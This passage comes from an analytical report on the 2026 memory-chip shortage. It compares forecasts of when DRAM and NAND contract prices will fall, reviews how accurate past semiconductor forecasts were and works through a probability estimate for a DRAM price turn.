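| TrendForce (18 November, midpoints) | +45% | 458 | Falls | – |
| Bernstein | +43% | 450 | Falls sharply | – |
| GF Securities, central case | +38% | 435 | –50% | 217 |
| Goldman Sachs | +32% | 416 | –19% | 337 |

The forecasts for 2027 are close. Goldman's forecast of a 32% rise implies an average price only 4% above the level in the fourth quarter of 2026. GF forecasts smaller quarterly rises of 6% and 3%, followed by two flat quarters, which would produce a higher average for the year.

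The forecasts for 2028 are much further apart. 金融界's *广发证券下修明年DRAM涨价幅度预测，但仍看多三大原厂* (2026) reports three cases from GF for conventional DRAM. The price falls from $16 a gigabyte in 2027 to $12 if demand is better, $8 in the central case or $4 in the worst case. GF says $8 is about the minimum price in long-term agreements and $4 is the price from before the AI boom. TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028* presents the $8 case as the most likely.

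GF's starting price of $16 a gigabyte, or $2 a gigabit, agrees with Counterpoint Research's forecast that DRAM will approach $2 a gigabit by 2027, twice the $1 peak of the 2018 cloud boom. GF's central case would bring the price back to that 2018 peak. Of these forecasts, only GF's worst case, at about 109 on the scale above, would return prices to roughly their level at the end of 2025.

GF's central case, in which prices halve in 2028, is hard to reconcile with its own supply figures. GF expects demand to exceed supply by 5% in 2027 and still by 4% in 2028, and prices quadrupled in 2026 with a shortfall of about that size. Buyers who can't get all the memory they want can't easily push prices down to the contract minimums. GF may have meant the three cases as a stress test of the makers' profits, which it calculates for each.

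Given those profits, prices could fall a long way before makers lost money. GF expects an industry gross margin of 80% at $8 a gigabyte and 60% at $4. Both figures imply production costs of about $1.60 a gigabyte. GF suggests that makers might cut production if prices fell, which would help support the contract minimums. However, makers would be giving up very profitable sales.

HBM could also slow the fall in DRAM prices. GF expects HBM to cost $29.60 a gigabyte in 2027, nearly twice as much as conventional DRAM. In 2028, HBM would cost three times as much in the central case and five times as much in the worst case. The two kinds of wafer earn about the same when HBM costs three times as much, so in the worst case makers would have a strong reason to move wafers to HBM if accelerator companies wanted more of it. That would shrink the supply of conventional DRAM.

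Other, less detailed forecasts also put the turn in 2028. Morgan Stanley's Shawn Kim warned that new fabs starting up from the end of 2027 would weaken makers' profits from 2028, 김 reports. Bernstein expected memory prices to rise 43% in 2027 and drop steeply in 2028 without fully returning to earlier levels, according to Notebookcheck. For SK hynix alone, Bernstein expected the average DRAM price to peak at $2.23 at the end of 2027. PC Gamer gives this as a price per gigabyte, but it is almost certainly per gigabit. In June, Jefferies expected prices to rise throughout 2027 and show the first signs of easing in 2028, according to Zafar's *Expert Warns Memory Prices Will Climb Up To 50% Per Quarter*.

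### Shortage through 2028 or longer

Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expects supply to be "much tighter" in both 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. He added that Micron had no "line of sight" to when the market would balance, Swain reports. If he is right about 2028, the market can't balance before 2029.

Micron has information that outside forecasters lack, such as how much memory its customers are requesting for 2028 and how quickly its own fabs will ramp up.

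The shortage has held back demand that would return if prices fell. Cloud providers and server makers have moved some servers from 96 and 128 GB memory modules to 32 and 64 GB ones, according to TrendForce figures that Swain cites. Phone and PC makers have also cut the memory in their devices. If these buyers went back to larger modules, they would take up part of the new supply in 2028.

HBM will also keep taking up a lot of DRAM wafer capacity, even if prices fall as Goldman forecasts. Goldman expects HBM revenue to grow by 18.5% in 2028 while the price of the same type of HBM falls by more than 20%. If the mix of products stayed the same, makers would have to ship about 50% more HBM. Goldman's forecast already includes this growth, so the growth alone doesn't explain Micron's gloomier view.

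Team Group, a Taiwanese company that builds memory modules from chips it buys, also expected in September that the imbalance would deepen in 2027, according to Han. Module makers are among the last customers chipmakers serve when supply is short. Their shortage could well outlast the one large cloud companies face, so Team Group and Goldman could both be right about their own part of the market.

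Some industry executives name later dates. Team Group has pointed to late 2028, and SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, whose conglomerate includes SK hynix, has pointed to 2030. ADATA, another Taiwanese module maker, has spoken of a decade-long shortage. A shortage could last until 2030 without any extreme assumption, for example if demand grows about 20% a year and supply 22%. A decade-long shortage is much harder to defend, because the longest price rise of the past 35 years lasted about three years and several very large fabs will open before 2030.

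Samsung and SK hynix provide evidence more through their contracts than through predicted dates for the shortage's end. 张 reports that Samsung has sold all the HBM it can make in 2027 at its target prices. SK hynix's contracts and negotiations extend to 2029. These contracts show that large customers want to secure their supply, but a customer might sign one as insurance without expecting a shortage in every year it covers.

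In its June PC market forecast, IDC assumed that the memory shortage would last through 2027 and expected average PC prices to rise 17% in 2026. TechInsights expects makers' margins to settle above the averages of earlier cycles, so it thinks prices are unlikely to return to their old level even after supply catches up.

### Why NAND flash turns a year before DRAM

TrendForce expects NAND contract prices to fall by 0–5% in the first quarter of 2027 and prices for every type of NAND to fall from the second quarter, Evertiq reports. On 1 December, TrendForce said the average price in the fourth quarter of 2027 would be 20–25% lower than a year earlier, according to 东方财富网's *TrendForce：预计到2027年第四季度 NAND平均售价将较今年第四季度累计下降20%—25%* (2026). If prices fall 2.5% in the first quarter, they would have to fall about 7% in each of the next three to match that forecast. GF forecasts a similar path, with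 prices flat in the first quarter and falling in the next three.

NAND supply is growing faster than DRAM supply, and makers need fewer new buildings to expand it. They can stack more layers of memory cells on each wafer and switch to QLC, which holds a third more data in the same number of cells by storing four bits in each instead of the usual three. TrendForce expects NAND makers to raise capital spending by 26.7% to $29.9 billion in 2027 and the number of bits to grow 25–30%. NAND also has no equivalent of HBM, which takes wafers away from ordinary DRAM.

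Demand for NAND is weaker too. North American cloud companies made up for the Chinese cuts in DRAM orders, which GF puts at only about 1% of world demand, but did not do so for the cuts in orders for data-centre drives. Phone and PC makers should use up their stocks of cheaper memory in 2027, and they are also likely to put less storage in their devices.

NAND's shortfall was about as large as DRAM's in the summer of 2026. TrendForce put it at 4–5%, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. With demand at 100 and supply at 95.5, supply growth of 27.5% gives

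95.5 × 1.275 ≈ 122

NAND demand would have to grow by 22% to absorb the added supply, and hardly anyone now expects that much growth. IT之家 reports that total NAND demand will fall in 2027, but even if demand stayed flat, the surplus would be 22% and prices would probably fall by much more than TrendForce forecasts. TrendForce more likely means that demand will be lower than it had expected. If NAND buyers respond to price as weakly as the earlier examples assumed for memory, the 22.5% price fall that TrendForce forecasts would clear a surplus of about 9%, which implies that demand at unchanged prices would grow by about 12%.

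The market had already begun to turn by November. Han (2026) reports in *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26* that suppliers said customers were still buying but prices could rise no further after about 18 months of increases. The Japanese maker Kioxia had become more cautious about the following quarter. NAND prices (evidently spot prices) then fell 20% in two weeks, according to TechSpot's *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks* (2026).

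FutureSearch notes that spot prices usually move one or two quarters before contract prices. By that rule, the November drop is consistent with NAND contract prices falling in the first half of 2027. The rule is less reliable for DRAM. DDR4 and DDR5 spot prices fell in early 2026, but conventional DRAM contract prices then rose about 60% in the second quarter. The slow decline in DRAM spot prices in November is therefore weak evidence of an early turn.

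NAND will still be expensive at the end of 2027. TrendForce has lowered its forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026 to a rise of 8–13%, which leaves the contract price at about 3.4 times its level at the end of 2025. A fall of 20–25% would leave it at about 2.6 times that level. Even if prices fell in every quarter of 2027, the average for the year would be higher than for 2026, because prices were so much lower in early 2026. Goldman's forecast of a 20% rise in NAND prices for 2027 therefore doesn't conflict with TrendForce's view of their direction. Goldman expects a 21% fall in 2028.

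NAND prices could still fall later or less than forecast. TrendForce named two things to watch: how quickly Chinese cloud companies use up their stocks, and whether China changes its restrictions on buying foreign GPUs. If those companies got more GPUs, they would also need drives for them.

### Where the forecasters disagree

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different events. BNP Paribas and Counterpoint both named mid-2027, but BNP Paribas meant that supply would meet demand, and Counterpoint meant that prices would stop rising. TrendForce expects prices to go flat in the second half of 2027 while DRAM remains scarce, so its forecast for that year is compatible with Micron's. No forecaster in the table who names a quarter for the first price fall expects it before the fourth quarter of 2027.

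The largest real disagreement among forecasters is about cloud spending in 2028, because servers use about half of all DRAM bits. The table shows how different growth rates in server demand would affect the market if Goldman's forecasts for supply and all other demand were right.

| Growth in server DRAM demand in 2028 | Result in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 29% | Shortfall of 4%, as in 2026 |
| 21% (Goldman) | Shortfall of 1% |
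| 19% | Balance |
| 11% | Surplus of 3% |

Micron's forecast requires growth above 29%, slightly below the 32% Goldman expects for 2027. That isn't implausible, but cloud companies would have to keep expanding almost as fast after two years of very heavy spending. Goldman sees delayed data centres and more efficient use of memory as the main risks to its forecast. Evertiq reports that some large AI data-centre projects planned for 2028 still need approval in the United States, and that the November 2026 elections could affect them.

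Investors were already more pessimistic than Goldman. 张 reports that, by the bank's calculation, the share prices of Samsung and SK hynix implied no growth in cloud companies' capital spending in 2028 and memory prices 40% below Goldman's forecast. Flat spending alone would not cause such a large fall. If memory prices fell by a fifth, cloud companies could buy 25% more bits with the same budgets, slightly more than the 22% growth in supply that Goldman expects. Even at 40% below Goldman's forecast, conventional DRAM would cost about twice as much as it did at the end of 2025.

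Forecasters also disagree about Chinese production. Goldman cites Chinese supply as a main reason for the smaller shortfall it now expects in 2028, while GF says China's DRAM makers are still struggling to meet demand at home. If CXMT grew by 45% instead of 32%, that would close Goldman's 1% gap. Notebookcheck relays a much larger estimate, that Chinese capacity could reach six million wafers a month in the second half of 2027 and end the shortage by 2028. That is about three times the capacity of the whole DRAM industry, so it must be a mistake. Six million wafers a year, or 500,000 a month, would be more believable.

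Forecasters disagree less about fab dates than they seem to. BNP Paribas refers to capacity opening in 2027, Morgan Stanley to fabs starting up at the end of that year, and TrendForce to substantial output in 2028. These are successive stages of much the same building programme. The number of tools chipmakers will install once the buildings are ready is still uncertain, and depends largely on the demand they see in 2028.

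### What the forecasters stand to gain

Memory makers benefit when customers believe the shortage will last. Micron is the clearest case, because it forecast a tight 2028 while negotiating prices and volumes for its 2028 supply. SK Group has the same interest through SK hynix. But executives face legal risks if they mislead investors, so their statements about current orders and inventories deserve more trust than their predictions.

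Team Group and ADATA buy chips and resell them in modules. They gain if customers buy early, and their inventories become more valuable as prices rise. Their reports that chipmakers have cut deliveries are useful evidence, but their forecasts of when the shortage will end deserve little weight. Suppliers' November warning that NAND prices could not rise further is more credible because it went against their own interest.

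TrendForce, Counterpoint, IDC, Sigmaintell and TechInsights sell research to companies that make or buy memory. They have no obvious reason to prefer high or low prices, though dramatic forecasts attract more attention. They also depend on memory makers for much of their information, which could make them slow to challenge what the makers tell them.

Banks and brokers earn money when clients trade shares, and many want business from the companies their analysts cover, which usually encourages optimistic forecasts. Goldman kept its "buy" ratings on Samsung and SK hynix after cutting its target prices, which were still nearly double the share prices. The cuts Goldman and Morgan Stanley made to their 2028 profit forecasts are therefore some evidence that the shortage will end sooner. But Samsung's shares closed on 23 November at their lowest since March, and analysts often lower their forecasts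 after investors have already sold. The November reports are probably partly a reaction to the market and so not wholly independent evidence.

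## How accurate such forecasts have been and how to build one

Chip forecasters usually see which way the market will move, but they underestimate how far and often get the date wrong. They rely on recent trends and on order books, which are least reliable at the height of a shortage. A new forecast can allow for these errors by starting from past cycles, adding the dates when new fabs are due to open, and giving the result as a probability.

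### Predictions about the shortage of 2020–22

In 2021 makers of cars, PCs and game consoles were all short of chips, and reporters often asked chip executives when the shortage would end. In April Pat Gelsinger, Intel's new chief executive, said it would take "a couple of years" because the industry needed that long to build extra capacity (SiliconANGLE, *Intel and TSMC CEOs say global chip shortage will drag on*, 2021). In May the German chipmaker Infineon warned that carmakers might have to wait until 2023 (Hetzner, *Sit tight, chip shortage likely to last to 2023*, 2021). By July Gelsinger expected supply to catch up in one to two years, while TSMC's C.C. Wei expected capacity to stay tight at least into 2022 (Axios, 2021).

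Late that year Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that demand would far exceed supply throughout 2022, according to TechRadar's *Intel CEO again warns that chip shortage will last until 2023*. Mark Papermaster, AMD's technology chief, expected supply to ease from the second half of 2022 and the market to balance in 2023, Techubs reported.

| Forecaster | Date | Prediction | What happened |
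|---|---|---|---|
| Gelsinger, Intel | April 2021 | Shortage ends around 2023 | PC chips were plentiful by the second half of 2022 |
| Infineon | May 2021 | Carmakers may wait until 2023 | Roughly right |
| Gelsinger, Intel | July 2021 | Supply catches up between mid-2022 and 2023 | The early end of the range was right for PC chips |
| Wei, TSMC | July 2021 | Capacity tight at least into 2022 | Right |
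| Huang, Nvidia | Late 2021 | Demand far above supply throughout 2022 | Nvidia had too many gaming chips by August 2022 |
| Papermaster, AMD | Late 2021 | Supply eases from the second half of 2022 | Roughly right, but a glut replaced the shortage |

Each of the wrong predictions was too late because buyers cut back before the new fabs opened. Gelsinger, for example, was right about how long new capacity would take but named too late a date. In August 2022 Nvidia announced charges of about $1.3 billion, mostly for excess inventory. By October Micron had reported a 45% drop in profit and Samsung was forecasting a 32% drop, according to TechInsights' *2023 Forecast, When Forecasting fails*.

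All six predictions concern one shortage, and the executives were all looking at orders that buyers had inflated in 2021, so the table is much weaker evidence than six separate cases would be. Suppliers have also predicted recovery too early. In 2023, TSMC expected its packaging shortage to ease towards the end of 2024, but demand for AI chips kept growing. Suppliers therefore tend to predict recovery too late when orders exceed use and too early when use is still accelerating.

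### Forecasts for years when the market turned

World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a non-profit organisation of chip companies, collects its members' sales figures and publishes forecasts for the whole industry. The table compares its forecasts with the results for four years in which growth changed sharply.

| Year | Growth in the year before | Forecast made the autumn before | Forecast made in May or June | Result |
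|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | +13.7% | +2.6% | –12.1% | –12.0% |
| 2022 | +26.2% | +8.8% | +16.3% | +3.3% |
| 2023 | +3.3% | –4.1% | –10.3% | –8.2% |
| 2024 | –8.2% | +13.1% | +16.0% | +19.7% |

The forecast for 2019 became more accurate only after the market had started to decline. Memory prices had been falling for months by the time WSTS (2019) predicted a 12.1% decline in chip sales, including a 30.6% drop in memory. In the same month, IDC's *Worldwide Semiconductor Revenue to Decline by 7.2% in 2019* (2019) predicted a much smaller fall.

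In 2022 the later forecast was worse than the earlier one. Sales grew quickly in the first months of the year, so WSTS nearly doubled its growth forecast for 2022 just as demand for PCs and phones was weakening. It also expected the market to grow 5.1% in 2023. By November WSTS (2022) had changed that to a 4.1% decline, and in June WSTS (2023) forecast a 10.3% decline. This last forecast was too pessimistic because sales in the second and third quarters were relatively strong, as Deloitte noted in its outlook for 2024.

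All four autumn forecasts fell between the previous year's growth and the eventual result, so WSTS predicted the direction of the change correctly but underestimated its size. The same was true of 2021, when most forecasters expected growth of 8–14%, according to a scorecard on the industry site SemiWiki, and sales grew 26.2%. Over these five years, the forecasts captured on average a little more than half of the change in growth. In 1961, Muth found that business surveys also underestimated changes.

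Memory forecasts have larger errors because memory sales fluctuate more. In late 2023 WSTS expected memory sales to rise by over 40% in 2024, to around $130 billion, but they rose by nearly 80%, to about $165 billion.

Some forecasters did better by thinking about the cycle. Malcolm Penn of Future Horizons came closest to the 2021 result and expected a downturn to begin in the fourth quarter of 2022. Memory companies' revenue fell 25% that quarter, according to SemiWiki. But Penn forecast 10% growth for 2022, three times the actual rate, so a forecaster can be nearly right about the date of a turn and still miss the annual figure. Penn is usually more optimistic than other forecasters, according to SemiWiki, which makes his forecasts more accurate in boom years.

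### How TrendForce's outlook changed

TrendForce's forecasts since September 2025 show the same lag. The table lists its successive outlooks for DRAM contract prices and for combined DRAM and NAND flash revenue.

| Published | Outlook for DRAM contract prices | Memory revenue in 2026 | Memory revenue in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2025 | Rise until late 2025, then fall from early 2026 | – | – |
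| 10 September 2025 | Fall in the first half of 2026, but by less | – | – |
| 29 October 2025 | DDR5 rises throughout 2026 | – | – |
| January 2026 | Rise through 2027 | $552 billion | $843 billion |
| May 2026 | Rise through 2027 | $889 billion | $1,280 billion |
| 30 July 2026 | Rise through 2027 | – | – |
| 25 and 27 November 2026 | Flat in the second half of 2027, fall from the first quarter of 2028 | $1,007 billion (implied) | $1,572 billion |

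In early September 2025, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) predicted that new production capacity would bring prices down from the start of 2026. A week later, TrendForce still expected a decline but was preparing to raise its demand forecasts because AI was increasing orders for servers. Seven weeks after that, it expected DDR5 prices to rise throughout 2026.

In September 2025, TrendForce forecast that prices would rise 8–13% in the fourth quarter. If they had done so and then fallen 5% in the first quarter of 2026, they would have ended that quarter about 5% above their level in the third quarter of 2025. They actually ended it 188% above that level, about 2.7 times as high as in that scenario.

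TrendForce's outlook for the fourth quarter of 2025 became accurate only about two months into the quarter, and its outlook for the first quarter of 2026 about one month in. By then buyers and makers had agreed on many of the prices. Forecasts for a quarter already under way therefore deserve far more trust than forecasts for the year ahead.

TechInsights underestimated the rise too. In the first quarter of 2026, DRAM prices passed the highest scenario it had modelled, the AI Stretch Case. TechInsights' *McClean Report April 2026* (2026) then forecast memory sales of $706 billion for 2026, about halfway between TrendForce's January and May forecasts. All three were well below the roughly $1 trillion that TrendForce's November figures imply.

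TrendForce raised its forecasts at least six times in a row between September 2025 and the autumn of 2026, counting its quarterly price revisions. If each forecast had used all the available information, the next revision would have been about as likely to go down as up, and the chance of six rises in a row would have been about 1 in 64. The revisions overlap, so this is only a rough test, but it suggests that TrendForce responded to news too slowly and that when it first cuts its forecasts, more cuts may follow.

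The November revision cut a very high forecast, and expected 2027 revenue was still 23% above the May figure. But the NAND outlook changed a lot in four months. In July, TrendForce expected the NAND shortage to become a surplus in the second half of 2027, according to Circuits Assembly. 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026) reports that by late November TrendForce expected oversupply and falling contract prices from the first half of 2027.

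Other forecasters revised their outlooks at about the same time as TrendForce, in response to much the same news. Goldman Sachs lowered its outlook two days before TrendForce, and GF Securities cut its 2027 DRAM price forecast within days, citing Chinese order cuts, according to EconoTimes' *GF Securities Lowers 2027 DRAM Price Forecast Amid Some China Order Cuts* (2026).

Forecasters have also been overconfident. In March, the hardware writer NewMaxx (2026) repeated a market researcher's claim about 2027 in *‘There is no scenario where memory prices correct in the second half’*. Eight months later, TrendForce published a scenario in which prices do correct in the second half of that year.

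### Prediction markets and probability forecasts

Public prediction markets offer little help in forecasting memory prices. Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts on future events, opened markets on the price of memory on 1 August 2026. *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals* (Armani, 2026) reviewed them later that month, when only $13,000 had been traded, so a few traders could have set the contract prices.

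Manifold, a site where people bet play money, had the question *will ram prices go down by the end of 2027* at 29% in the spring of 2026. The question's rules refer to prices at the end of 2026, so nobody can tell which year the 29% applies to. The rules also cover retail memory kits, not contract prices, and one trader asked what the prices had been when the question opened.

The prediction market for GPU rents is somewhat larger. By 27 July traders had bought and sold contracts worth $4.4 million on Kalshi and $285,000 on its rival Polymarket (Roberts, 2026, *Kalshi’s CEO is racing to build a futures market*). Two days before a contract closed, its price typically differed from the final result by about 10%. Kalshi's August contract on the H200 chip settled on the month's average rent, and traders should have known the rents for most of the month by then. An error of 10% in such contracts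 suggests too little trading.

Kalshi also uses its markets to estimate rents up to a year ahead, and in the summer those estimates were roughly flat. On 17 August a B200 rented for $6.17 an hour, and Polymarket's traders put the chance that it would end the year below $6.00 at 65%. By 28 November the implied rent was $9.52. Even if the August and November figures come from different indexes, the traders evidently missed a large rise.

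Markets with more trading may produce better forecasts. CME Group (2026), the largest American futures exchange, planned to list contracts on H100 and B200 rents on 5 October, each representing a month's rent for one GPU. Intercontinental Exchange was preparing a competing product, according to The Next Web's *Kalshi builds a forward curve for computing power*. Traders in both would bet on future rents, and accelerator buyers could use the contracts to protect themselves against price changes.

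The most useful probability forecast is *When will DRAM/NAND memory contract prices, which have risen sharply since 2025* (2026), by FutureSearch, a company that uses AI to make forecasts. It gives a range of dates for the first quarterly fall in the contract price of either DRAM or NAND.

| Chance that prices have fallen | By |
|---|---|
| 10% | April 2027 |
| 25% | July 2027 |
| 50% | October 2027 |
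| 75% | July 2028 |
| 90% | April 2029 |

FutureSearch made this forecast in August and based the middle date on TrendForce's view that NAND would be in surplus in the second half of 2027. If NAND contract prices fall in the first quarter, as TrendForce now thinks possible, that will be before even FutureSearch's earliest date. The forecast is for whichever kind of memory falls in price first, so its date is too early for DRAM alone.

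### A worked forecast for DRAM

A forecast needs an event that everyone can check. The example below estimates the chance that, in at least one quarter up to the end of 2027, TrendForce will report a lower average contract price for conventional DRAM than in the quarter before. The probabilities are illustrative, and readers with better information can substitute their own.

Past upturns give a starting estimate of the chance that contract prices will stop rising by the end of 2027. The current rise began in April 2025, so it had lasted 20 months by early December 2026 and would reach 33 months at the end of 2027. Of the three big upturns since the early 1990s, the pandemic one is no longer useful because it lasted only about 6 months, and the current rise has already outlasted it. The other two lasted about 26 and 36 months, so one of the two ended before month 33, which gives an estimate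 of 50%. Adding the smaller upturn of 2013–14, which lasted about two years, would raise it to 67%. With so few cases, either figure is little better than a guess.

The fab schedule lowers the estimate. New fabs will add little output before 2028, and even a maker that began equipping an empty cleanroom in December 2026 would not reach volume output before then. Prices could still fall in 2027 without a collapse in demand if node migration or CXMT added more bits than expected. A surprise as large as Micron's revision of 2026 supply growth would close the gap. Suppose the chance that supply alone brings the first price fall by the end of 2027 is 20%.

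Demand could also break suddenly, as it did in 2018 and 2021. Deloitte counted seven downturns in chip sales between 1990 and 2023, or about one every five years. That is roughly a 20% chance each year, or a little over 5% each quarter. With 5% a quarter, the chance of at least one break during 2027 is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19

Prices avoid a fall only if demand holds up and supply alone doesn't bring prices down. The total chance of a fall is therefore

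1 − (0.81 × 0.80) ≈ 0.35

The example gives a 35% chance that DRAM contract prices will have fallen by the end of 2027, below the starting estimate of 50%, mainly because the new fabs arrive so late. The answer changes considerably with the inputs.

| Chance of a demand break each quarter | Supply alone: 10% | Supply alone: 20% | Supply alone: 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 26% | 45% |
| 5% | 27% | 35% | 51% |
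| 10% | 41% | 48% | 61% |

The historical rate may be too low for 2027 because a few cloud companies now account for so much of the demand, or too high because long-term agreements make their orders firmer.

The calculation assumes that the two causes are independent, but they would tend to happen in the same year, because extra supply would bring prices down more easily if demand were also weakening. The total would be 20% if they always overlapped as much as possible and 39% if they never overlapped. Any error from this assumption is smaller than the effect of changing the inputs across the table.

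Contract prices may take a quarter to respond to cancelled orders. If they do, a break in the fourth quarter of 2027 would come too late to count, and leaving that quarter out lowers the total to 31%.

The same method gives a range of dates. The middle column of the next table contains assumed probabilities based on the fab schedule. They rise most in 2028, when Idaho and Yongin should begin to add meaningful output. The last column combines them with a 5% chance of a demand break in each quarter.

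| By | Supply alone has brought prices down | Prices have fallen for either reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | 5% | 14% |
| End of 2027 | 20% | 35% |
| Mid-2028 | 45% | 60% |
| End of 2028 | 65% | 77% |
| End of 2029 | 85% | 92% |

The chance of recovery passes 50% in the spring of 2028, slightly later than TrendForce's base case. The spread is much wider than the single quarter between TrendForce's two scenarios, which seems right because TrendForce missed the peak by at least a year. A forecaster who trusted Micron's view of 2028 could lower the 65% to, say, 30%, which would bring the total for the end of 2028 to 54%.

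To forecast when rationing will end instead, a forecaster would need to change the middle column. The chance of a demand break could stay the same, because a break would end rationing about as quickly as it lowered prices.

### Signals that should change the estimate

Some figures have moved before DRAM contract prices in the past, though none has been reliable on its own.

| Signal | How early it has moved | Position in early December 2026 |
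|---|---|---|
| Spot price compared with contract price | One or two quarters before contract prices | DDR5 spot price falling slowly, but still above contract |
| Buyers' inventories | About one quarter before the 2021 fall | Large at some Chinese cloud companies |
| Tool orders | 17 to 33 months before volume output | Orders for Yongin placed; most of Samsung's P5 orders expected in spring 2027 |
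| Cloud companies' spending | About one quarter after prices fell in 2018 | TrendForce expected 50% growth in 2027 |

Spot prices fell in the spring of 2026, but this was a false sign of recovery. Retail prices of DDR5 kits also fell in several countries, but TrendForce judged this to be a short-term adjustment by consumers, according to PC Gamer. Contract prices kept rising. In March TrendForce had explained that spot buyers were holding back because spot prices were so far above contract prices, and it expected the gap to narrow. A falling spot price is therefore weak evidence of recovery while it remains above the contract price, as the DDR5 spot price still did in late November.

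Inventories were a useful early sign of both the fall in memory prices in late 2021 and their steep rise in early 2026. In 2021, phone brands lowered their production targets at the end of the second quarter, and they and their distributors were soon holding too much stock. TrendForce then forecast that server DRAM prices would fall by up to 5% in the fourth quarter, TechPowerUp reported, and PC memory prices fell in October. In November 2025, TrendForce found that DRAM makers had low stocks and that stocks were falling among most groups of buyers.

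But inventory levels did not predict the start of the present upturn. At the end of 2024, TrendForce's *Passive Buyer Strategies Drive DRAM Contract Prices Down Across the Board* (2024) reported that buyers and distributors held large stocks and that suppliers' stocks were growing. It correctly forecast that prices would fall in the first quarter of 2025, but by April they were rising because older types of memory had become scarce.

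New tool orders are the best early evidence about supply in late 2028 and 2029, but they are of little use for forecasting 2027 because tools ordered now take too long to start producing chips. If Samsung delays its orders for P5 next spring, or SK hynix leaves part of Yongin empty, a forecaster should lower the supply estimates for late 2028 and 2029. Either could also mean that the makers expect weaker demand, which would make a price fall more likely in the meantime.

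Cloud companies usually update their spending plans when they report quarterly results, so the next major updates should come in late January and February 2027. Memory orders are a better guide than overall budgets, because cloud companies' total spending didn't fall until early 2019, after DRAM prices had begun to drop. A cut in planned spending would still be important in 2027.

Share prices react quickly, but it is hard to tell from them when memory prices will turn. South Korea's main share index fell 33% in July 2026, led by SK hynix and Samsung, Armani reports, yet DRAM contract prices kept rising for at least two more quarters. If contract prices first fall in early 2028, investors will have been about 18 months early.

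A forecaster can work out how much a signal should change the estimate by comparing how often it appears before a fall with how often it appears otherwise. Suppose the spot price drops below the contract price ahead of 80% of price falls, but also in 30% of similar periods when no fall follows. Starting from 35%, the new estimate is

(0.35 × 0.80) ÷ (0.35 × 0.80 + 0.65 × 0.30) ≈ 0.59

If false alarms occurred in 50% of those periods, the estimate would rise only to 46%. Given the false alarm in the spring of 2026, the 50% rate is the safer assumption when spot prices fall but stay above the contract price.
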